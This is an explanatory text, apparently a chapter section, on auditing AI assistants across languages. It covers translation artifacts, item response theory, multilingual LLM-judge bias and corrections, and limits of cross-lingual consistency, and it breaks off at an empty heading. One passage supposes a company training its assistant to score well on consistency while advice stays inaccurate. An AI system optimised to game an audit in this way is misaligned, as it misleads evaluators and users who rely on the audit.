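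Translation can add grammatical clues that were not in the original question. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) describes a question about people who feared that spilled wine would ruin a bed and a blanket. One of the two was not ruined, and the system has to choose which. In an existing Ukrainian translation, the verb has a neuter ending, which matches the word for "bed" but not the word for "blanket", so a system could answer correctly from the grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues fixed this by listing all the possible endings. Hambleton warns that translators can also add a clue by making the correct option longer than the wrong ones.

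A faithful translation can also describe an unfamiliar situation. Hambleton reports that Chinese eighth-graders did disproportionately badly when asked to estimate the product of 98 and 11, because their schools did not teach estimation. The translators had not noticed any problem. A model's training text could have a similar effect, since it probably contains much less about American sales tax in Hindi than in English.

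### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way for every group that takes it. In an audit, this means that systems of equal ability should have the same chance of each result, whichever language the test is in. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a necessary condition for comparing scores between groups. They give a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

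F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the result on the test, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability that the test should measure, y is a particular level of that ability, and g is the group, which in this case is the language. F describes how likely the different results are. The equation means that if you already know how able a system is, knowing the language of the test does not change what results you should expect. For a single question marked right or wrong, it becomes:

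P(correct | ability, language) = P(correct | ability)

An assistant can be less able in Hindi than in another language without violating invariance, and a lower score in Hindi then measures that difference correctly. Invariance fails when an assistant is equally able in both languages but still scores lower in one of them.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

An auditor can't observe ability directly. Item response theory is a way of estimating it from a table of right and wrong answers, along with the difficulty of each question, or "item". The simplest version uses one number for each system and one for each question:

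P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

A program finds the values of θ and b that best fit the answers. A question that even strong systems get wrong receives a high b. The formula uses only the difference between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its result. Programs therefore need a fixed reference point, and they often set the average ability to zero.

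Suppose an auditor gives 100 systems the same test in English and Hindi and estimates question difficulty separately for each language, setting the systems' average ability to zero both times. If the systems are 0.4 units weaker in Hindi on average, every Hindi question will look 0.4 units harder than it is.

To correct for this, the auditor uses anchor questions, which they have good reason to believe are equally hard in both languages. "What is 15% of 200?" might be one. In this invented example, the Hindi version of the ibuprofen question uses the formal word for a blood thinner:

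| Question | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Hindi | Increase | Increase beyond the anchors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ibuprofen and a blood thinner | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The anchors all look 0.4 units harder in Hindi, so the auditor attributes that difference to the systems being weaker in Hindi. After subtracting 0.4, the ibuprofen question is still 1.6 units harder. If chance would not easily explain this remaining gap, the question shows differential item functioning.

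One such question can create a gap by itself. Suppose an assistant has an ability of 1 in both languages and takes a ten-question test. Nine questions have a difficulty of 0 in both languages, so it has a 73.1% chance of getting each one right. The tenth is the ibuprofen question, with a difficulty of −0.5 in English and, after the correction, 1.1 in Hindi. The assistant's chance of getting it right is 81.8% in English and 47.5% in Hindi. Its expected scores are:

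English: (9 × 73.1 + 81.8) / 10 = 74.0%

Hindi: (9 × 73.1 + 47.5) / 10 = 70.5%

The assistant is equally good in both languages, but the expected gap between its test scores is about 3.4 points. On a 100-question test, one question whose difficulty changed in translation would add only about 0.3 points to the gap, but ten would produce a gap of about 3.4 points again.

### What about 100 models showed

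In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to two translated tests. They gave MGSM to 102 models in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, in seven languages.

They first ranked the questions from easiest to hardest in each language and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's W, is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.544 for MGSM and between 0.514 and 0.659 across the six subject areas of Global MMLU. For MGSM, this means the rankings in any two languages had an average correlation of about 0.50. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

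The rankings were more stable for science and medicine (average W of 0.647) than for the other four areas, including business and the humanities (0.564). Dhar and colleagues suggest that mathematical and factual content depends less on language.

They then compared individual questions with their English versions, using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the remaining MGSM questions and 31.8% of the remaining Global MMLU questions showed differential item functioning. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%.

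These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the most stable questions. If none of the anchors had a problem, 48.3% of the 187 questions tested would equal about 36% of all 250 questions in MGSM. The shifts can also go in either direction, so their effects on the overall gap may partly cancel out. But individual shifts were often large. For a model whose ability matched a question's difficulty, a typical flagged shift would change the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

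The question-by-question results don't fit the division between science and other subjects. Science, technology and maths had the largest share of questions flagged, at 45.1%, compared with 32.6% for business and 25.9% for medicine. Perhaps the difficulty estimates were more precise for the science questions, which would make shifts easier to detect. Business had the largest average shift, which is some reason to check translated questions about money especially carefully.

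All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so they were much smaller than the leading assistants. A formal Hindi word that confuses a small model might not confuse a leading one.

An auditor using this method also needs answers from many models, because one assistant's result on one question is far too little to estimate difficulty. Hambleton notes that 50 people per language can be enough to detect bad translation errors, because these often have large effects, but an auditor would still have to test dozens of other systems. The method also doesn't work for separate exams in each language, because they have no questions in common to use as anchors.

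If the anchor questions have become harder in translation, a perfectly translated question will look as if it has become easier. Dhar and colleagues chose their anchors from the same answers they analysed, so they had no independent evidence that the anchors had stayed equally hard. It would be safer for bilingual experts to choose the anchors before seeing any results.

### When every question shifts

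Even well-chosen anchors can't reveal a change that affects every question equally. Suppose the Hindi translations are all slightly awkward, which makes each question 0.4 units harder. The formula gives exactly the same probabilities as it would if the translations were perfect and the systems were 0.4 units weaker in Hindi:

σ(θ − (b + 0.4)) = σ((θ − 0.4) − b)

The anchors become harder along with the other questions, so the method attributes the whole change to the systems. This is a serious weakness, because the auditor mainly wants to know whether the assistant itself is worse in Hindi.

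There is evidence that the style of a translation can have such a broad effect. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave the same questions to 25 models trained to choose between fixed options. The models saw each question in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. One of the tests, Belebele, measures reading comprehension, and the other, XNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. The average accuracy was:

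| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele, the average gap with English was 4.7 points with human translations and 1.1 points with the language model's. An auditor could therefore find nearly equal scores or a clear gap, depending on whether a person or a language model translated the questions.

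Du and colleagues think the language model's translations were probably easier because they stayed close to the English, keeping its phrasing and word order where a native speaker would write something else. But the human translations might also have contained more mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which tested two models on reading and maths questions in 43 languages, also found that accuracy on machine translations was no lower than on human ones, though it was at most marginally higher.

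One way to estimate the overall effect of translation is to write half the questions in English and half in Hindi, and translate each half into the other language. Suppose the assistant is really q points better in English, and translating a question costs it t points in either direction. The gaps in favour of English will be:

questions first written in English: q + t

questions first written in Hindi: q − t

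If the two gaps are 7 and 3 points, the difference in quality is their average, 5 points, and translation lowers scores by 2 points. This only works if the two sets cover similar topics and translation lowers scores equally in both directions. The second condition may not hold. In the eye-disease test that specialists wrote in Portuguese, all six models did better on the English translations than on the originals, so translating into English may lower scores only slightly or even raise them.

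### Can auditors repair the questions?

Supporters of translated tests can reply that a test with bad questions should be fixed rather than abandoned. Their best example comes from Peter and colleagues. On the original MGSM, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Part of the gap arose because the program that read the answers expected English number formats and misread French ones, such as "2.000" for two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. Correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4 points and the English score by 2, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

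This is strong evidence that most of the original gap did not come from GPT-5, but weaker evidence that the remaining gap is accurate. Peter and colleagues looked for translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked whether the models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the question. This could hide a real weakness as well as fix translation errors, because a well-translated question that most models get wrong in French would also be revised. The new translations also came from a language model, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that this alone can make questions easier.

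The search also missed some errors. A German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly. Peter and colleagues found the mistake only by reading the question.

An auditor can reduce this bias by asking bilingual experts to judge the translations without knowing which questions the assistant got wrong. The experts should also look for questions that became unusually easy, because repairing only those that became harder will raise the Hindi score.

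Software can help choose which translations the experts read first. In the pipeline from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge scores each translation and flags errors. A model corrects the translations that fail, and the judge scores them again. People then review every translation that still fails and a fifth of those that pass after correction. The auditor should also sample translations that pass the first time, because LLM judges miss many errors. When Thellmann and colleagues compared several LLM judges with professional translators, the best judge, GPT-5.2, scored only 0.55 out of 1 for marking the same errors as the translators.

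Repairs can also fail, so an auditor has to test repaired questions again. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), a panel revised 37 of the faulty questions from the Hebrew and Russian test and gave them to candidates again. The difference between the languages shrank for 27 questions, 12 of them significantly, but grew for eight.

Deleting every flagged question would be simpler but could hide bad advice. If Hindi speakers actually use a word that the assistant doesn't understand, the question exposes a failure that matters to them. *Language effects in international testing*, a study of school science questions in English, French and Arabic, goes further, arguing that language is an inextricable part of what such tests measure. Statistics can flag the question about blood thinners, but a Hindi-speaking pharmacist has to decide whether its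 wording is unnatural or the assistant should have understood it.

Uncorrected translation errors may add only a little to the overall gap. Thellmann and colleagues studied five English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with translation errors, but the ranking of systems mostly stayed the same. If a tenth of an auditor's questions had such errors, they would add 0.6 to 0.8 points to the gap, which could still matter if the auditor is trying to show that the gap is under 2 points.

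### Translating the questions back

An auditor can also translate the questions back into English, as Garg and Fetzer did. Even an auditor who reads no Hindi could then catch some mistakes, such as a missing "not", a changed day of the week, or the word "simple" added to the question about interest.

Back-translation would miss the problem with the blood thinner, because "स्कंदनरोधी" comes back as "anticoagulant", which is correct. The clue in the Ukrainian question would also disappear, since English verbs have no gender. Hambleton gives the example of "sales tax" and "hamburger", which translators may leave in English in a Chinese test. Both are easy to translate back, but a Chinese reader may not know what they mean. A good translation that rephrases a sentence naturally, on the other hand, may come back quite different from the original.

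Back-translation can reveal large changes in meaning, but it provides little evidence that two questions are equally hard. The University of Michigan's guidelines for international surveys no longer recommend it and advise using a team of translators instead. Hambleton prefers to have two people translate the test independently and a third reconcile their versions, with back-translation as an extra check. For the ibuprofen question, one translator might choose the everyday phrase and the other the formal term, and the third would have to determine which one patients use.

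## Whether graders are equally strict in every language

If a human or automated grader is stricter in Telugu than in English, an audit will show a gap between the two groups of users even when their questions are equally hard and the advice they get is equally good.

Suppose an assistant gives good answers to 90% of questions in both English and Telugu, a major language of southern India. An LLM judge passes or fails each answer. It wrongly passes 20% of bad answers in both languages. But it passes 95% of good answers in English and only 85% in Telugu, perhaps because it knows fewer Telugu medical terms. The scores are:

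English: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%

Telugu: 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 20% = 78.5%

The audit reports a gap of nine points, all of it created by the judge.

A lenient judge can also hide a gap. Suppose only 85% of the Telugu answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of those but also 45% of the bad ones. The Telugu score is then 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 45% = 87.5%, the same as the English score, despite a real gap of five points.

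### Correcting the scores

An auditor can undo these errors by measuring two things about the judge in each language. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If p is the true share of good answers, the observed score is:

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

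p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, specificity is 80% in both languages, so the corrected scores are:

English: (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%

Telugu: (0.785 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.65 = 90%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

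The auditor has to measure the judge separately in each language. Using the English sensitivity for Telugu would give 0.585 / 0.75 = 78%, widening the false gap from 9 points to 12. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that measurements on one system's answers carry over to another system only if the judge behaves the same way on both. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the correction's denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

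Correction is worthwhile even if the judge is equally strict in both languages. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% in each, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 7.5 points.

### How many answers people have to grade

To measure sensitivity and specificity, experts have to grade a sample of the answers that the judge has graded. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the auditor wants each corrected score to have a margin of error of 3 points, and the judge can grade an almost unlimited number of other answers. With the error rates in the first example, the experts would have to grade about this many:

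| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Experts check the judge | 450 | 1,320 |
| Experts grade alone | 385 | 385 |

In this example, the auditor would do better to ignore the judge. The judge's errors add more uncertainty than its extra grading removes, especially in Telugu. If the judge graded only 1,000 Telugu answers, the margin would be about 4 points even if the auditor knew its sensitivity and specificity exactly.

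A judge starts to save the experts work at about 93% accuracy, if 90% of answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones. At 96%, the experts would need to grade fewer than 200 answers per language. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

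### Identical answers, different verdicts

One way to test a judge is to give it the same answers in many languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models this way, including GPT-4o, on five tasks covering 25 languages in all. Every answer was correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them.

They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating the verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate grader:

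kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, which is low, but kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ. On questions about a short passage, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in any two languages would agree about 95% of the time by chance. Its kappa implies that they agreed about 96% of the time.

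The acceptance rates are more useful to an auditor because they measure each judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts. On school maths problems, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted 64%. The study included no wrong answers, so it can't show whether the judges were too lenient.

Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts made them more consistent, but giving it a more detailed rubric didn't. Taking a majority vote of three models protected against choosing the worst one but didn't always outperform the best. On the passage questions, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the worst model and 0.36 for the best. Combining one judge's verdicts across languages by vote isn't reliable either. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), doing so was substantially worse than using the original judge on two benchmarks.

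*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) included bad answers as well, in 122 languages. The good answers were reading-comprehension exercises translated by people. The researchers made the bad ones by shuffling the passages, questions and options so that they no longer belonged together. In languages with less digital text, the judges tended to give good exercises lower scores and bad exercises higher ones. Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade, gave one good exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that the question was disconnected from the passage. It gave a shuffled exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, with feedback that the passage supported the question well.

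Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found a more general leniency. They gave eight automated graders identical replies in 23 languages. The four LLM judges' average scores were up to half a point higher, on a five-point scale, in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian or French. The other four graders, reward models trained to give replies a numerical score, showed a similar pattern. With the same pass mark in every language, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. One reward model accepted 23% of a set of replies in English and 67% of the same replies in Ukrainian.

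That pass mark was the median score, where a small shift in scores changes many verdicts, so other pass marks might produce smaller differences. In most cases, though, the graders still picked the better of two replies more than 90% of the time. So an auditor shouldn't take a grader's skill at ranking replies as evidence that it is equally strict in every language.

If an assistant mostly gives good answers, the pattern Son and colleagues found would lower its score in a language like Amharic, while the pattern Zhou and colleagues found would raise it. So an auditor can't guess from how much digital text a language has whether the scores will be too high or too low.

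### Has the problem shrunk?

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested whether graders are equally strict across languages on questions with a clear right answer. They gave three recent judges 311 exam questions in 23 languages, pairing each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Jev is a cheap model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of writing text.

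| Judge | Average of sensitivity and specificity | Same verdict as in English | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

The rise in kappa from about 0.3 to 0.95 exaggerates the progress. Half of the answers in the newer test were wrong, so chance agreement was only about 50%. With chance agreement at that level, GPT-3.5's 96% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.92 instead of 0.14.

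The weaker judges also make opposite mistakes. In low-resource languages, Jev accepted about one in six of the wrong answers after rejecting them in English, compared with about one in fifty for GPT-6.1. Qwen more often rejected right answers that it had accepted in English. An auditor using Jev could therefore miss a real gap in Yoruba, where only 77.5% of Jev's verdicts matched its English ones, while one using Qwen could report a gap that doesn't exist.

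Advice is harder to judge than exam answers. Liu and colleagues also had the three judges rate open-ended replies in 47 language varieties for qualities such as cultural relevance. The judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, and GPT-6.1 did no better than the others. People may also disagree with each other about these qualities, but an auditor still has little reason to trust even a leading judge on whether advice is complete or easy to act on.

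### LLM judges compared with people

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human graders in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, and government bodies in several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts for it. Most were attempts to get two models to help with things like crime or invasions of privacy. The graders decided whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

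The judge and the human graders disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed in at most 5% of cases in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. Japanese has far more digital text than Kiswahili, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain these differences.

The most common disagreement was over replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. The judge often passed these, while people failed them. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the reply. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier account of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them.

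An auditor can't tell from these rates how to correct a score, because a disagreement rate of 15% could mean that the judge wrongly passed many bad replies, wrongly failed many good ones, or did some of both. The rates may also combine different kinds of disagreement. The French team reports that the judge and the human grader disagreed in only 3% of cases on whether a reply was acceptable, but more often on whether it was a refusal.

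Evidence about financial explanations is thinner. In Ahmed, Almond and colleagues' *Money talks* (2025), staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, graded simple definitions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for 241 financial and economic terms. The researchers compared the grades with automated measures of each definition's readability and its similarity in meaning to a reference definition. Neither measure had a meaningful relationship with the total human score, but similarity had a small link with accuracy. A definition that scored 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 similarity scale was 1.7 percentage points more likely to average at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy.

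Some definitions close to the reference got poor marks for childish examples, while others got high marks for explaining the term differently. But most of the human marks were 4s and 5s, which left little variation for the automated measures to predict. The pilot shows that simple automated measures can miss what experts care about. It didn't use an LLM judge, and it covered only English, so it doesn't show whether the measures miss more in Hindi.

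Many researchers don't check their judges in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 23 had compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, which was sometimes English. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but checked it against people only in English. Eight papers had no such check, including three that judged replies in languages with little digital text.

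### Human graders can be unequal too

The correction assumes that human verdicts are correct. If doctors who grade in Telugu pass vague answers that doctors who grade in English would fail, the corrected scores will contain the same bias, however many answers the doctors grade.

In the joint exercise, most languages had few graders, and Farsi had only one. Graders sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Without a second grader in each language, it is hard to tell how bad the judge's 15% disagreement rate in Telugu was, because two Telugu speakers might have disagreed with each other just as often.

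Norms also differ. In the exercise, replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which can seem impolite. A grader who expects a clear "no" could mark down a reply that a Japanese reader would understand as a refusal. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a request meant to test for copyright violations became harmless. A grader in a country with longer copyright could have judged the same reply differently.

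Expert graders have this problem too. Several of the FCA graders said they found it difficult to score definitions consistently, and they often went back to adjust their marks. They all worked in English for the same organisation, so graders in different countries and languages would probably find it harder to apply the same standard.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes recommends more detailed rubrics. For the ibuprofen question, "warns about bleeding" leaves more to the grader's judgment than "says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and names a symptom that needs urgent care". But a detailed rule can also lead every grader to make the same mistake. The Cantonese grader had to accept a reply that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because under the guidelines its warning made it acceptable.

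### Four remedies

**Shared anchor answers.** Every panel marks the same set of anchor answers, translated into its language and mixed in with the assistant's real replies. Bilingual experts agree beforehand which anchor answers are good. If the English panel passes 90% of the good ones and the Telugu panel passes 80%, the Telugu panel is probably stricter. The auditor needs about 200 good anchor answers to detect a difference of that size reliably, or perhaps fewer because both panels mark the same ones. The auditor also needs bad anchor answers to check whether a panel is too lenient.

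However, graders may react to an awkward translation instead of the advice. Translated anchor answers can also lack the errors that a model makes when it writes directly in Telugu. In the joint exercise, for example, one Telugu reply switched into English partway through and began describing the actress Reese Witherspoon, whom the question hadn't mentioned.

If the same bilingual doctors grade both languages, the auditor should shuffle the replies together, so that a grader who becomes stricter during the day doesn't affect one language more than the other. But bilingual doctors may be poor stand-ins for patients who read only Telugu. When a Telugu sentence follows English phrasing too closely, the doctors can use their English to work out what it means, and may pass an answer that would confuse the patient.

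**Blind regrading of translations.** The auditor translates a sample of Telugu replies into English and a sample of English replies into Telugu. New graders then mark them without knowing the original language or the first verdict. Suppose English graders pass the translated Telugu replies 6 points more often than Telugu graders passed the originals. Going the other way, Telugu graders pass the translated English replies 10 points less often than English graders passed the originals. If s is the extra strictness of the Telugu graders and t is the number of points that translation costs, then:

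s − t = 6

s + t = 10

So the Telugu graders are 8 points stricter, and translation lowers scores by 2 points. As with questions translated in both directions, this method works only if translation lowers scores by the same amount in each direction. Grading is also hard to keep blind if the translations sound unnatural, so each batch should include translations from other languages.

**Translating every answer into English before judging** is the easiest remedy, because the auditor can use one English judge for everything. The judge no longer needs to know Telugu, but its verdict depends on the translator, who may tidy up a sentence that a Telugu speaker couldn't follow. The joint exercise includes a Telugu reply that its graders called incomprehensible. Their approximate English translation says that a man lives in Yokohama, was born in 1984 and became a film star. Apart from one garbled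 sentence about his mother, the translation reads fairly smoothly, and a judge that saw only the English would have little reason to suspect that the original made no sense.

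## What agreement between languages proves

An auditor who has no reliable grader in Hindi can still compare the assistant's Hindi answers with its English ones. For questions with a single right answer, this comparison puts an upper limit on the accuracy gap between the two languages. It shows much less about how accurate the answers are in either language.

### A limit on the gap

Suppose an auditor asks 500 parallel questions in English and Hindi, and each has one right answer that is the same in both languages. The assistant's answers match on 480 questions and differ on 20. The disagreement rate, d, is 20/500, or 4%.

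When two answers match, they are both right or both wrong, so the question adds nothing to the gap. When they differ, at most one can be right. It follows that:

accuracy gap ≤ d

error rate in English + error rate in Hindi ≥ d

On these 500 questions, then, the gap is at most 4 points. The two error rates add up to at least 4%, so accuracy averaged over the two languages is at most 98%. But it could be far lower. These results would also produce 20 disagreements:

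| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 290 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 190 |
| Right only in English | 10 |
| Right only in Hindi | 10 |

The assistant gets 300 questions right in each language, so it is only 60% accurate in both, with no gap at all.

If the disagreement rate d were as high as 40%, the assistant would have to be wrong at least 20% of the time in at least one of the languages. It still might not be worse in Hindi, because the errors could be split evenly between the languages.

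Experts can turn the limit into an exact figure by marking only the 20 disagreements. If they find that the English answer is right on 13, the Hindi answer on 4 and neither on 3, the accuracy gap on the 500 questions is (13 − 4)/500, or 1.8 percentage points. They mark 40 answers instead of 1,000, but they still won't know how many of the 480 matching pairs are wrong.

### When the limit fails

Many questions have several good answers. Asked for a safer painkiller than ibuprofen, an assistant might suggest paracetamol to an English speaker and a visit to the pharmacist to a Hindi speaker, and both answers could be sensible. So different answers don't prove an error, and the rule about error rates fails. The limit on the gap still holds as long as matching answers deserve the same mark, but it may be too loose to use. When Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues compared health answers, GPT-4o's caveats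 in other languages were inconsistent with its English ones at least 60% of the time, which would make the limit at least 60 points.

The limit also fails if the auditor compares less of each answer than the graders would mark. For example, if the auditor compares only the main advice, the limit applies only to that advice.

Software usually does the comparing, and it makes mistakes. Suppose bilingual readers check the 20 pairs that it flagged and find that 15 really differ. They also check 100 of the 480 pairs that it called matching and find that 2 differ. That suggests about 10 missed disagreements among the 480:

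corrected d = (15 + 480 × 2/100) / 500 ≈ 5%

The limit on the gap rises from 4 points to about 5. But 2 in 100 is a rough estimate, and the number of missed disagreements could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34. With 34, the limit would be nearly 10 points. An auditor who wants a tight limit should therefore check many of the pairs that the software called matching.

Even with perfect software, the 4-point limit applies only to the 500 questions asked. If they are a random sample, the disagreement rate for all questions of that kind could plausibly be as high as 6%.

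When the correct answer depends on the country, agreement between languages can indicate an error. Suppose the auditor asks 100 questions in English for a user in Britain and in Hindi for a user in India, choosing only rules that differ between the two countries. If 15 pairs of answers match, at least 15 of the 200 answers are wrong. The auditor needs to know that the rules differ, but not what they are. With these questions, the disagreement rate no longer limits the accuracy gap. An assistant that always gave the correct British answer in both languages would have a disagreement rate of zero and an accuracy gap of 100 points.

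### Consistent but wrong

Real models can be very consistent and very inaccurate. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, extended 12 English tests to 61 languages and measured how often a model chose the same option in two languages. One of the tests, MultiNLI, asks whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. These are the results for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, averaged over languages for accuracy and over pairs of languages for consistency:

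| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.1% | 77.4% |

The smallest model did no better than guessing but was the most consistent of the four, probably because it chose the same option for nearly every question. On average, it gave the same answer in two languages to 86.2% of the questions but answered only 32.7% correctly. Even if every correct answer matched, it must have given the same wrong answer in both languages to at least 86.2 − 32.7 = 53.5% of the questions.

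More accurate models tended to be more consistent, so consistency is some evidence of accuracy. But there were other exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic subjects, GPT-4o was twice as accurate as the largest Gemma model (38% against 19%) but less consistent (42% against 53%). This comparison is rough because Han and colleagues scored GPT-4o on its written answers but Gemma on the probabilities it gave to each option. The Gemma models were also base versions, not yet trained to chat, so these scores are a poor guide to today's assistants.

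Training can also improve consistency and accuracy by different amounts. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, built a set of 58,807 multiple-choice facts in 12 languages and used it to compare ways of training two small models. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model the right answer in each language. Another method, DCO, trains it to favour the same options in every language. For OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English, the results were:

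| Training | Accuracy in nine high-resource languages | Accuracy in three low-resource languages | Right in all 12 | Consistently wrong in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.7% | 37.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.8% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| DCO | 47.6% | 39.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best accuracy and DCO the best consistency. DCO greatly increased how often the model was right in all 12 languages, but also how often it was consistently wrong. The trade-off was smaller for the other model, Qwen-2.5, where DCO again gave the best consistency and its accuracy was close to that of supervised fine-tuning.

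A company that knows an auditor will score consistency could train its assistant to give matching answers across languages and earn a better score, while many users got advice that was no more accurate. Von Rad and colleagues warn that better recall across languages may spread incorrect facts too.

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, show another way to raise agreement. They took unfinished English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced the subject with its name in another language, and compared the model's continuation with its continuation of the original. In some models, copying part of the internal activity from the English version into the mixed one made the continuations more alike. But if the English continuation was wrong, copying could reproduce the mistake in the mixed version.

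### Shared errors

Answers in different languages usually come from the same model, so they can easily share a mistake. In 2021 an influential US panel lowered its recommended starting age for bowel-cancer screening from 50 to 45. A model that had learned mainly from older English pages might tell a user in Texas to start at 50, whether the user asked in English or Spanish. The two answers would agree even though the advice is outdated.

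Adding more languages may not expose the error. If the model gives the same outdated age in ten languages, all ten answers may come from a single source.

Asking several companies' models is better, but they share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

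*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported an even higher figure, 87%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so an auditor who used the majority answer as the reference would have marked some of that model's correct answers wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from several graders

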